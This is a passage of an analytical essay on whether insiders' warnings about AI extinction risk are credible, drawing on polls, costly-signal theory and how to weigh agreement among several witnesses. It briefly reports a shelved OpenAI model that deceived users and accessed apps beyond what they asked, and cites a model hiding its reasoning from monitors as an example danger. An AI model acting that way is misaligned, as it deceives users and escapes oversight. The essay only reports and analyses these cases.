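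The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft and Amazon already had enormous revenues and did not need a dramatic story to raise money, whereas a start-up with no product might. The marketing charge therefore fits OpenAI's early years best. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023 he said he didn't think we would all go extinct, and his September 2024 essay about the future didn't mention extinction. One reader of the newsletter thought Altman seemed to have used the fear to win funding and dropped it once safety was no longer profitable. The journalist largely agreed that this had happened somewhere in the industry, but guessed that Altman had believed what he wrote in 2015 and that investors, lawyers and the threat of regulation had since made him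 more careful. Either account would explain these statements, so they can't show which is right.

In September 2026 Altman and Amodei were both calling for AI development to slow down, although neither of their companies was short of investors. This counts against the theory that they talk about danger only when they need money. A sceptic could still point to Anthropic's upcoming stock market listing, or argue that a slowdown benefits companies that are already ahead.

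A weaker suspicion of the chief executives remains after all this, because some of them gained from the fear and may have used it. It hardly applies to Coxon, who had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested and who told Anthropic's customers that the company was reckless. Coxon wrote that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt", but someone taking part in a stunt would write that too, so the denial is weak evidence.

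A motive is not enough to show that Anthropic planned the whole episode. Hubinger's quick reply doesn't show it either, because colleagues who follow each other on X can reply that fast without any plan. Hard evidence of coordination would be a message from a manager asking him to post. The companies' failure to attack Coxon also doesn't show that they welcomed what he wrote. After the outcry over OpenAI's nondisparagement agreements in 2024, a company that attacked a departing critic could expect worse press than one that kept quiet.

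### Fears older than the companies

Benthall is suspicious of the timing, but he grants that the fear of extinction is old and motivated many founders of AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Musk has gone as high as 20%. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Hubinger's "over 10%" was unremarkable next to these. Axios suggests that it caused a panic because researchers use such numbers loosely, to express great uncertainty about a new technology, while the public hears them as it would hear Boeing's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds of disaster for the next generation of aircraft.

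Hamiel uses the same history against Hubinger. He finds the estimate unsurprising because Hubinger used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. Yudkowsky has argued for decades that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone.

Insiders who feared AI before they joined a company are probably sincere, since nobody adopts a belief to sell a product that doesn't exist yet. But their long-held fear is weak evidence of inside knowledge, because people who feared extinction before joining, and fear it just as much now, may have learned nothing there that bears on the question. Companies also recruit safety researchers largely from people who already worry about AI, so an outsider should expect to find worried people on those teams whatever the models are like. Pointing out that insiders held their beliefs before joining therefore answers the charge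 of marketing, but it also removes some of the authority that made people listen to them.

It would help to know whether an insider's estimate rose or fell after they saw the company's unreleased work. A change would at least suggest that they had seen something that affected it. Hubinger gave his current estimate but not his original one.

### Six weeks, four months or three years

Bremmer gave no source for the six-week figure, which appears to be wrong. Coxon told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months, and Axios gives the same figure, though it calls him a "low-level" employee "for all of four months". Bremmer also left out OpenAI. In the post he was answering, Coxon claimed three years of pretraining research across the two companies.

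The corrected figure still matters for part of what Coxon said, because four months is not long to judge whether a company of Anthropic's size is acting responsibly, especially for someone outside the meetings where executives decide what to release. His verdict on OpenAI draws on much longer experience, and his forecasts about the technology draw on all three years and on work that put him close to the relevant data. Axios points out that the big AI companies use new models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future models months in advance. Even a junior pretraining researcher works with that kind of data.

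A head start of a few months makes an insider's opinion about next spring's models useful, but it adds little to a prediction about the end of the decade.

Being close to the models may also distort an insider's judgement. Axios contrasts a mid-career manager, who uses AI as a better search engine and can't see what the fuss is about, with an Anthropic employee who watches the models improve all day and spends nights and weekends with other enthusiasts, discussing whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humankind. Hamiel more rudely describes Coxon as "huffing the fumes from the AI psychosis factory". Insult aside, the worry is reasonable even if Coxon is honest, because people who talk mostly to each other can all become sincerely convinced of the same mistake. In the running example, that would raise the 0.2 probability that an honest insider warns about a danger that isn't there.

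### Grudges, rivals and causes

Critics have more grounds to question Leopold Aschenbrenner's motives than Coxon's. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 and accused him of leaking information. Aschenbrenner said he had angered the company by sending board members a memo about security too weak to keep out foreign spies, but OpenAI denied that this was why it had fired him. He then published *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting superhuman AI within a few years, and started an investment fund that bets on the prediction. His possible grudge and his financial stake have no bearing on whether a foreign intelligence service could have stolen from OpenAI in 2024, which a competent security audit could have established.

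The cause of a grudge matters more than its existence. If Aschenbrenner's account is right, his anger and his warning came from the same events. Companies that ignore safety complaints will have more angry former employees than companies that act on them, so a grudge of this kind is weak evidence in favour of the warning. Someone angry about a missed promotion is more like the promoter in the example, because the anger would be there whether or not the danger was. Outsiders often can't tell the two apart, since a company has every reason to present a grudge about safety as a personal one. Toner's account of Altman is hard to judge for the same reason. She lost her board seat in the fight she was describing, but she says the fight was about his honesty.

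The suspicion that a warning serves a rival has been strongest in Musk's case. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He had incorporated xAI, a competitor to OpenAI, that month. A pause would have given xAI time to catch up, so his signature added little to the letter's credibility. But he had been giving the same warning for almost a decade before he had an AI company to protect, and the later conflict of interest does not discredit those earlier statements.

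Hamiel also argues that people who predict doom gain an audience that wants more such predictions, and end up supplying them. This surely happens. But a frightening warning attracts attention whether it is true or false, so the reward would tempt an insider with a real discovery as much as one without. The temptation is stronger for someone building a career as a commentator than for an engineer who speaks once and goes back to work.

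### What the sceptics say about the danger itself

Hamiel's better argument doesn't depend on motives. He advises asking anyone who claims that AI will kill everyone how it would happen. He says the usual answer is that a super-powerful AI will "figure it out", which he calls magic. This objection holds against both Coxon's thread and Hubinger's post, because neither describes a sequence of events that a biologist or a military planner could examine.

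Hamiel is less convincing about the evidence. He cites a study in which RAND, the American research institute, could not show in any of its scenarios that AI would definitely threaten humanity with extinction, yet "could not rule out the possibility". He takes this as a typical refusal to rule out a minuscule probability. But failing to prove that something would definitely happen doesn't make it improbable, and the sentence he quotes contains no estimate of the probability.

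He also says there is no evidence today for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a rapid cycle. In the same month, Anthropic estimated in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. That is still some way from a system that improves itself unaided, but it is evidence, and insiders would see this kind of development first.

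Benthall attacks from another direction. He uses a standard formula from the study of disasters:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the thing that might do harm, the exposure is the value of what it might harm, and the vulnerability is how badly the hazard would damage it. The exposure here is clearly every human life, but Benthall complains that nobody specifies the hazard or the vulnerability. If the fear is that someone will use AI to design a supervirus, the hazard is the virus, and whether any virus could kill everyone is a question for epidemiologists. If the fear is that AI systems will dominate humanity, he would ask people who study how societies resist domination, and look at who pays for the machines and how easily people could sabotage their supply of energy and parts.

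This may be the most damaging objection to insiders as witnesses, because even those who are honest and well informed about AI may not know the answer. But while epidemiologists can say how deadly a virus might be, they can't say how much an unreleased model would help someone trying to make one. Insiders can measure that, and a warning limited to it would be much harder to dismiss than one about the fate of humanity.

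Some sceptics mainly want more attention paid to other harms from AI. Hamiel recommends the reply to Coxon by the psychologist Gary Marcus, who has argued for years that language models are further from human-level intelligence than their makers think and that the harm they already do gets too little attention. Benthall likewise considers more mundane losses far more likely than extinction. This could persuade a government to deal with fraud or unemployment first, but the fact that smaller harms are more probable does not make extinction less so.

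### How the public took the warnings

Commentators may be more suspicious than their readers. On 13–15 September 2026, days after Coxon's thread, the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) calls these sceptics "a loud minority".

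The question was about leaders, so it measures belief in the marketing charge, not the grievance charge. No one has measured how many people thought Coxon was bitter or too junior to know.

Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) reports that 63% of respondents in the same poll saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity (17% were "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate), while 22% saw a very small risk or none. Since only about half of the respondents thought the leaders sincere, at least one in eight saw a moderate or greater risk without believing that the leaders meant their warnings, and must have got that worry from somewhere else.

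Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that only 24% of adults had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none at all. The two polls suggest that many Americans think AI leaders are sincere about the danger but do not trust them. An executive who believes that the product might kill everyone, and keeps building it, has given people a good reason for distrust. Axios similarly argues that when the companies say tomorrow's AI could be vastly more powerful, the obvious response is to ask why they are racing to build it.

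It is harder to say whether the September warnings changed anyone's mind. Before the summer, 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Later polls used different questions, so their higher numbers don't prove a shift. Quinnipiac did repeat one question from its March poll, on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers had barely changed.

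Over a longer period, opinion has divided along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that between 2023 and 2026 concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also shows a party gap. The gap is narrower in the Politico poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. Platformer expected vague warnings to push believers and sceptics in opposite directions, but YouGov found a rise in concern among liberals and almost no change among conservatives.

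A good part of the spread among the polls comes from their wording. The polls also include CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and the Associated Press survey described in Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

| Source | Date (2026) | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Is AI likely to make humanity extinct? | 27% yes |
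| The Express Tribune, on Politico's poll | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% moderate or higher |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Americans | Will AI models act on their own to harm people? | Most worry that they will |
| YouGov, with *The Economist* | 18–21 September | Americans, by party | How serious are the risks of AI? | "Very serious": 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents, 29% of Republicans |
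| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Adults nationwide | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Ortutay and Sanders, on the AP-NORC poll | Published 8 October | Adults | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% yes |

People can be "somewhat concerned" about something they think very unlikely, which is probably why Quinnipiac's figure is so much higher than Jain's. Quinnipiac also found that 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own, so the public's main fear is closer to Benthall's than to Coxon's.

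### Experiments on motive

In *Causal Inferences about Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two suspicions that a listener may have about a speaker. Listeners who suspect a reporting bias doubt the speaker's sincerity, because they think the speaker knows the truth but is unwilling to say it. Those who suspect a knowledge bias doubt the speaker's accuracy, because they think the speaker's background has given them a lopsided picture that they sincerely believe. Critics who call insiders' warnings marketing allege a reporting bias, while Hamiel's phrase "psychosis factory" alleges a knowledge bias. In the psychologists' experiment, a politician's speech in favour of environmental protection persuaded participants more when his background or his audience had led them to expect the opposite view.

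For *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed people an interview with a habitual criminal. He persuaded nobody when he argued for more lenient courts, but when he argued for tougher ones he was about as persuasive as a respected public official who made the same case.

Listeners who know about a speaker's motive don't necessarily allow for it correctly. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar they had seen briefly from a distance, with advice from someone who had examined it closely. Advisers paid more for accurate estimates suggested about $16 on average. Advisers paid more for high estimates suggested about $20, or about $24 if the estimator had been told of their incentive, apparently because the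 disclosure made them feel freer to exaggerate. Estimators who knew about the incentive discounted the advice, but too little. They guessed about $18 on average, compared with $17 when the incentive was secret and $14 when advisers were paid for accuracy.

All three experiments used strangers and small stakes, and none involved a whistleblower, so they are a rough guide at best to how people hear a warning about extinction. Still, they suggest how the charge of marketing weakens the credibility of an insider like Hubinger. An employee who says that the company's product might kill everyone ought to gain credibility, as the criminal did, because the statement seems to hurt the speaker's own interests. Listeners who believe that fear sells AI will instead see the statement as serving those interests, and the added credibility disappears. Someone who has resigned keeps more of it, provided that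 the audience believes they gave something up by leaving.

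## What does giving up a job or equity prove?

The day after he resigned, Coxon denied that his warning was marketing. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills, because he had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. Economists call an act a costly signal if only sincere people would find it worthwhile. Whether Coxon's departure qualifies depends on what he gave up and what he could have expected in return.

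### The condition for a costly signal

Michael Spence set out the test in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which asks why employers value education. In his model, employers can't tell which applicants are able. An able worker is worth 2 to them and a less able one 1. They pay 2 to anyone with at least y units of education and 1 to everyone else. The education teaches nothing useful for the job. Each unit costs a less able worker 1, in effort and fees, and an able worker 1/2.

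A less able worker who studies y units ends up with 2 − y, which is worse than the 1 they would get without studying if y is more than 1. An able worker ends up with 2 − y/2, which is better than 1 if y is less than 2. If employers require 1.5 units, only able workers study, so employers can identify them by their diplomas.

The same reasoning applies to an insider who gives something up in order to warn the public. The act separates sincere insiders from insincere ones only if

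gain to an insincere insider < cost of the act < its worth to a sincere insider

In a hypothetical case, an insider must forfeit shares worth $400,000 to resign and speak out. The attention might bring speaking fees and a book contract worth $150,000, and better job offers worth another $100,000. Insincere insiders, who care only about these rewards, would give up $400,000 to gain $250,000, so they stay. Sincere insiders would receive the same rewards, but they also value the public hearing the warning at $300,000. Leaving is worth $550,000 to them, so they go.

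| Value of the forfeited shares | Insincere insider | Sincere insider | What the audience learns from a resignation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | Leaves | Leaves | Nothing about sincerity |
| $400,000 | Stays | Leaves | The speaker is sincere |
| $700,000 | Stays | Stays | There is no resignation to learn from |

At $700,000 the price stops honest people as well as bluffers, and the public hears from neither.

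A real audience rarely knows these amounts. It may find out roughly what the shares were worth, but it has to guess what rewards the insider expected and how much the insider cared about the danger. The loss also counts as evidence only if the insider chose it. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, so losing his job does not by itself show that he would have given it up for his beliefs.

### How much a sacrifice moves the estimate

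A sacrifice affects the audience's estimate of the danger by changing its view of the speaker. Let s be the chance that the speaker is sincere. Sincere insiders warn, as before, with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not. Suppose that insincere ones warn half the time whatever the truth, which is a milder assumption than the earlier one about promoters who always warn. Then

likelihood ratio = (0.6s + 0.5(1 − s)) / (0.2s + 0.5(1 − s))

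Both lines average over the two kinds of speaker.

| Chance that the speaker is sincere (s) | Likelihood ratio | Estimate of the danger, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 0.75 | 2.1 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 22% |
| 1 | 3 | 25% |

Suppose that the audience starts with s at 0.5, and that 30% of sincere insiders but only 5% of insincere ones would forfeit their shares to warn. Among 200 insiders, half of each kind, 30 sincere and 5 insincere ones would forfeit their shares, so 30 of those 35, or 86%, are sincere. The likelihood ratio rises from 1.6 to 2.4, and the estimate of the danger from 15% to 21%.

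No sacrifice can raise the ratio above 3 on these assumptions, because an honest insider who has misread a test is as willing to give up a fortune as one who has read it correctly. People have given up far more than shares for religious and political beliefs that contradict each other, so some of them must have been sincere but wrong. An audience that already trusts the speaker learns nothing more about the danger from the sacrifice.

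A large loss might improve accuracy indirectly, since people about to lose a fortune have a reason to recheck the evidence. If rechecking cut the chance of a sincere false alarm from 0.2 to 0.1, the ratio for a sincere speaker would rise to 6 and the estimate to 40%.

But the people who resign are probably among the most alarmed of those who saw the evidence, and in a large company the most alarmed person may be badly mistaken. OpenAI had about 4,000 employees, according to Newser's *OpenAI Showers Workers With Record $1.5M Stock Packages* (2025). If each of them independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of quitting over a danger that wasn't there, the company would lose at least one such person in 98% of years. The 0.2 in the example is the chance that one particular insider raises a false alarm, and the chance that someone in a company of thousands does so is much higher. An audience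 would need to know how many colleagues saw the same evidence and disagreed.

### Coxon's shares

Coxon told Mills that Anthropic employees have to stay six months before any of their shares vest, or become their own. He has not said how large his grant was. OpenAI paid its employees an average of $1.5 million each in stock in 2025, which Newser puts at about 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies in the year before they went public. If Anthropic paid Coxon anything like that, his first six months of shares were worth several hundred thousand dollars.

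The timing of Coxon's resignation is better evidence of his motives than the amount he gave up, since anyone who leaves a job gives up future pay. He could have waited until November, collected his first shares and then posted the same seven messages. Someone acting for money would have waited. Someone seeking attention might have hurried because Anthropic's stock market listing was only weeks away, but only if they valued the extra attention more than the shares.

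How much a resignation proves depends partly on company policy. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI dropped a vesting restriction on new hires in December 2025 as AI companies competed for staff. A researcher who left OpenAI after four months would now presumably keep some shares, so leaving would show less about their motives than before.

Coxon still holds OpenAI shares from his previous job, and the public doesn't know how many. When he told Mills he had nothing to gain, he was referring only to Anthropic's valuation. If talk of extinction raises the value of AI companies, as Hamiel believes, Coxon stood to profit through OpenAI. If it leads to the temporary ban he suggested, his OpenAI shares would probably lose value, and his warning would have cost him more than he has claimed. The shares also make the loss of his Anthropic shares easier to bear. To weigh these effects, an audience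 would need to know how many OpenAI shares he has and whether he can sell them. Coxon could publish both without revealing anything about AI, although he may prefer to keep his finances private.

He has gained attention. The *Regulation, Policy, Governance* page of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) lists a conversation between him and the political philosopher Rob Reich on 9 November 2026. A researcher four months into a job would not normally receive such an invitation. Sincere and insincere speakers would both want it, so accepting it does not show whether he is sincere.

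### Kokotajlo's refusal

Unlike Coxon, who gave up unvested shares, Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing shares that had already vested. When he left in April 2024, OpenAI was still asking departing staff to sign its nondisparagement agreement. Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in the news outlet Vox the following month. She wrote, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that anyone who refused to sign could lose all the vested equity they had earned, "which is likely worth millions of dollars". The agreement also barred those who signed from acknowledging that it existed.

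Kokotajlo refused, and wrote online that the shares he was giving up were probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He told the *New York Times* they were worth about $1.7 million, which would leave the family with roughly $300,000.

He said he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in future, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say and the prospect of media attention scared him a little. Someone hoping to profit from publicity would be unlikely to act this way. He was prepared to give up most of his family's wealth for this freedom, even though the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from publishing evidence that would let others verify his warnings.

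Kokotajlo may have kept his shares in the end, if OpenAI did what it later promised. After Piper's report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not take them from people who refused to sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision for taking shares back, but said he had not known about it. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, a blog post on the affair, reproduces his statement that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and Hannah Getahun reported it for Business Insider.

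The evidence of his sincerity depends on what he expected to lose when he made the decision, so that outcome does not weaken it. If Altman was right that OpenAI had never used the clause, an employee who knew this could have refused to sign at little risk. But few departing employees could have known, because the agreement forbade signers from discussing it. Since Altman's promise, someone who refuses to sign risks much less than Kokotajlo thought he did, so the refusal is weaker evidence of sincerity.

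### Hinton, Leike and Sharma

Geoffrey Hinton probably had the least money at stake. He left Google in May 2023 at the age of 75, after a decade there, and Mills notes that researchers who resigned from Google over safety presumably did so after their stock had vested. Retirement would have been an ordinary next step even if he had no warning to give. Saying that part of him regretted his life's work was a greater sacrifice than leaving, because his reputation rests on that work.

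Hinton's fear was also fairly new. According to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he said he had once thought general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner.

Jan Leike, Sutskever's co-lead on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, took a larger risk. Both men left on a Tuesday in May 2024. That Friday, Leike posted that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This was the day before Altman made his promise about vested shares, so Leike criticised the company while its exit documents still threatened critics' shares. But Anthropic hired him before the end of the month. Researchers whom rivals are eager to employ can soon replace lost pay, whether or not they are sincere. The content of his post counts in his favour, because he was describing his employer's treatment of his own field, which he had seen for himself.

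It is hardest to find a selfish motive for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril". Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reports that he left partly to write poetry. Poetry pays much worse than AI research, and he did not leave for a rival company. He may have kept some vested shares, but he gave up a salary and future grants that most people would find hard to refuse. However, he attributed the peril to several crises, of which AI was only one, and he described no event at Anthropic that an outsider could look up. His departure is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but little evidence of how dangerous Anthropic's models are.

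### When leaving pays

People who resign can't know in advance how much attention they will get. Lichtenberg reports that Sharma's announcement drew about a million views in two days and Leike's drew 6.1 million. Coxon's passed 100 million, though Lichtenberg considers its message nearly the same as Leike's. One explanation he gives is that the public had meanwhile turned against data centres. Another is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whatever the evidence. Since a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, Lichtenberg concludes that Coxon's reach does not make him more credible than Sharma or Hinton.

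Coxon's reach does affect how an audience should judge the next person to resign, because a famous resignation tends to make later ones less convincing. The earlier cases gave Coxon no reason to expect 100 million views, but anyone who resigns after him can hope for something similar. If the expected rewards in the invented case rose from $250,000 to $450,000, insincere insiders would be willing to forfeit $400,000 in shares, and the sacrifice would no longer distinguish them from sincere ones.

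Leaving can also be profitable without any publicity. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026, after eight months, to found a company that would sell training data to the leading AI laboratories. He advised his former colleagues to take the money while they could, because he feared that AI companies' revenue would never catch up with their spending. Ho was not warning about extinction, but an employee who is might also think the company's shares are overvalued. That employee would lose little, in their own view, by forfeiting the shares, and could present a financial decision as a moral one.

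An insider who expects AI to kill everyone by 2030 may also value the shares less, since there would be little time to spend the money. In that case the belief makes the sacrifice smaller, just as ability makes education easier in Spence's model. This helps the signal work, because a bluffer who expects to live to spend the money gives up the shares' full value.

Refusing to sign can help a career too. In an online discussion of Kokotajlo's decision, one commenter argued that anyone who had signed such an agreement with a leading AI company should be ruled out of senior posts in AI safety. Kokotajlo later became an independent AI forecaster, a job where a lifelong ban on criticising OpenAI would have been a serious handicap. Still, he is unlikely to have refused for the sake of his career, given how much money he thought he was giving up.

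### Who can afford to resign

The same loss hurts a rich person less than a poor one. Economists often assume that each halving of a person's wealth hurts about equally. On that assumption, a family with $2 million that loses $1.7 million has suffered almost three halvings, while a family with $20 million that loses the same amount has suffered about an eighth of one, so the first family feels the loss roughly twenty times as strongly. The dollar value of forfeited equity is therefore weak evidence of how much someone sacrificed without some idea of what they had left.

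Employees can lose more than shares by resigning. A foreign engineer on an American H-1B work visa generally has 60 days after leaving a job to find another employer or leave the country. A parent may depend on the company's health insurance. These insiders would send a very strong signal by resigning, but they are the least likely to do it. The public mostly hears from people who can leave more easily, whose departures prove less. When a company's employees stay silent, the reason may partly be their finances, much as it may be their confidentiality agreements.

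Supporters could compensate insiders for what they lose by resigning, and one commenter suggested raising money for this after Kokotajlo's refusal. But if a fund repaid $200,000 of the $400,000 in the invented case, the net cost would fall to $200,000, and insincere insiders would leave too. More true warnings would reach the public, but the sacrifice would do less to distinguish them from false ones. A fund could reduce this problem by paying only people whose evidence it had examined in confidence. The public would then rely more on the fund's judgement of that evidence than on the sacrifice.

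### Insiders who stay

Employees who criticise their company and stay can have as much to lose as those who resign. They may be dismissed, lose all their unvested shares, or have to work every day with colleagues who resent them. A 20% chance of losing $2 million in unvested shares has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $400,000. But employees who suffer no retaliation keep everything, and an outsider can't easily estimate how likely retaliation was. For example, Hieu Pham wrote on X while employed at OpenAI that he finally felt "the existential threat that AI is posing". If OpenAI tolerates such posts, he risked little by writing it.

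Hubinger's public support for Coxon was probably more awkward. Lichtenberg reports that Hubinger gave his estimate of the risk of extinction and wrote that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. The second statement was an admission about his own field of research, and it is more useful to an outsider than the estimate because Anthropic could answer it by publishing a plan.

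Sceptics sometimes ask why people who believe AI is dangerous keep working at these companies. The question is fair, because resigning shows that someone's actions match their words. But an employee who thinks someone will build the technology anyway may sincerely believe they can do more good by staying. And although an insider who leaves may become easier to believe, their information may be out of date after a year or so. Coxon's knowledge of Anthropic's unreleased models stopped in September 2026 and becomes less useful with each new model, whereas Hubinger can still see the latest test results.

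### Costly signals from companies

Companies also have to persuade people who can't see their evidence, usually that they take safety seriously. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), the paper Altman disliked, examines this problem. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote it for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It defines costly signals as statements or actions that will make the sender lose something if they back down or break a promise. This is broader than Spence's idea, because a sender who keeps the promise may lose nothing.

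They describe four kinds, drawn from research on international relations. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* covers the same four and explains that they matter in that field because war can result when states cannot send credible signals. The categories also fit insiders fairly well.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | CSET's examples for AI | An insider's equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if they break a public commitment | A public commitment to test models | Testifying under oath |
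| Sunk cost | At the start, with no way to recover it | Licensing and registration of algorithms | Forfeiting vested shares |
| Installment cost | In the future, over time | Continuing verification of AI systems | Staying in the job and risking retaliation |
| Reducible cost | At the start, though later gains may offset it | Investing in AI models that are easier to interpret | Resigning and then joining a rival |

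Testimony under oath has an advantage over giving up shares, because it exposes liars to prosecution and requires much less sacrifice from honest witnesses. An insider who can't afford to lose $400,000 can still swear to what they saw. But an oath only helps with observations, not forecasts, and a witness who is honestly mistaken does not commit perjury.

CSET's main example of a costly signal from an AI company is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner class this as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up future revenue. They considered the report on risks that OpenAI published alongside GPT-4 a less successful signal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since said that the company lost its lead in consumer AI because of the delay, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic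 had Claude before ChatGPT*. He has an interest in describing the delay as a sacrifice, but ChatGPT's success suggests that Anthropic did give up something valuable.

In a more recent case, OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back. Gangwar (2026) says in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was meant to be a major improvement at working without human help.

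Cancelling a launch in the middle of a race with competitors was a reducible cost for OpenAI, in CSET's terms, and may have come to only a few weeks of extra revenue. The company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before, as Gangwar notes, so it still had new products to sell. It announced a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The decision also fails, or nearly fails, Spence's test. A company that cared nothing for safety would still have had a good reason to withhold the model, because customers don't want software that deceives them and opens their apps without permission. The cancellation would be stronger evidence of concern for safety if the model had endangered the public while pleasing its users, for example by reliably helping them make weapons.

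OpenAI does not seem to have staged the announcement, which counts slightly in its favour. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story, and OpenAI confirmed it later that day. CSET points out that not all signals are intentional, and an audience may reasonably give more weight to a decision a company made before it knew the public would hear of it.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests judging a signal by its fakeability, or how easily someone could send it without doing what it is supposed to show. Outsiders can see that GPT-6.1 Astra is not on sale, but a company could cancel a model because it cost too much to run and then cite safety. Resignations have the same weakness, since anyone can confirm that Coxon left Anthropic but only he knows why. OpenAI could do more about this than Coxon can, by publishing its safety threshold before testing each model and the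 scores afterwards. That would tie its hands, because outsiders could see when it had released a model that failed.

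## How much does it add when several insiders say the same thing?

An insider's sacrifice, however large, shows only that this one person is sincere, and in the running example that raises the estimate to at most 25%. A second insider who gives the same warning can raise it further if the two looked at different evidence, because they are then unlikely to have made the same mistake. But outsiders rarely know whether the evidence was different.

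### Three observations or one

Suppose that three insiders warn, and that each warning has a likelihood ratio of 3. If they formed their beliefs from separate observations, the audience can multiply the ratios:

odds after three warnings = 1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/9

Odds of 27 to 9 are a probability of 75%. But if all three insiders heard about a single test result from the colleague who ran it, and all would react to it in the same way, the second and third warnings were bound to follow the first. They add nothing, so the estimate stays at 25%.

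If the audience thinks the three insiders are equally likely to be separate observers or to share a source, the chance of a real danger when all three warn is about 30%, not the 50% that comes from averaging the two cases. Of 1,000 companies, half would have three separate observers and half would have three people who share a source. Each half would include 50 companies with a real danger and 450 without. Separate observers would all warn at about 11 of the 50 (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216) and about 4 of the 450 (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). People with a shared source would all warn at 30 of the 50 and 90 of the 450. That makes about 134 companies with three warnings, of which about 41 have a real danger.

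In 120 of those 134 companies, the insiders share a source. People who rely on one source always agree, while people who looked separately often don't, so unanimous agreement is a sign of a shared source. If ten insiders all warn, the same calculation gives 25%, lower than with three. Ten separate observers would hardly ever be unanimous, so the audience can be almost certain that these ten share a source.

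An audience can therefore learn more by asking three insiders how they know than by finding a fourth. If the three turned out to have run different tests, the estimate would rise from 30% to 75%.

### Agreement on details

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann model agreement among witnesses in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). Each witness is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and answers at random, and the audience doesn't know which. Suppose an insider has an even chance of being reliable and, if unreliable, warns half the time. This insider warns with probability 0.75 if the danger is real and 0.25 if it is not, so the ratio is again 3.

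Agreement adds more when an unreliable witness is less likely to tell the same story by chance. An unreliable witness could easily say "there is a serious danger." Suppose there are ten particular dangers an insider could name, such as a model that hides its reasoning from the people monitoring it, and that unreliable insiders name one of the ten at random. An insider then names the hidden reasoning with probability 0.55 if it is real and 0.05 if it is not, a ratio of 11. A particular danger is less probable than danger in general, so its prior here is 1%.

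| Separate insiders who agree | "There is a serious danger" | One particular danger |
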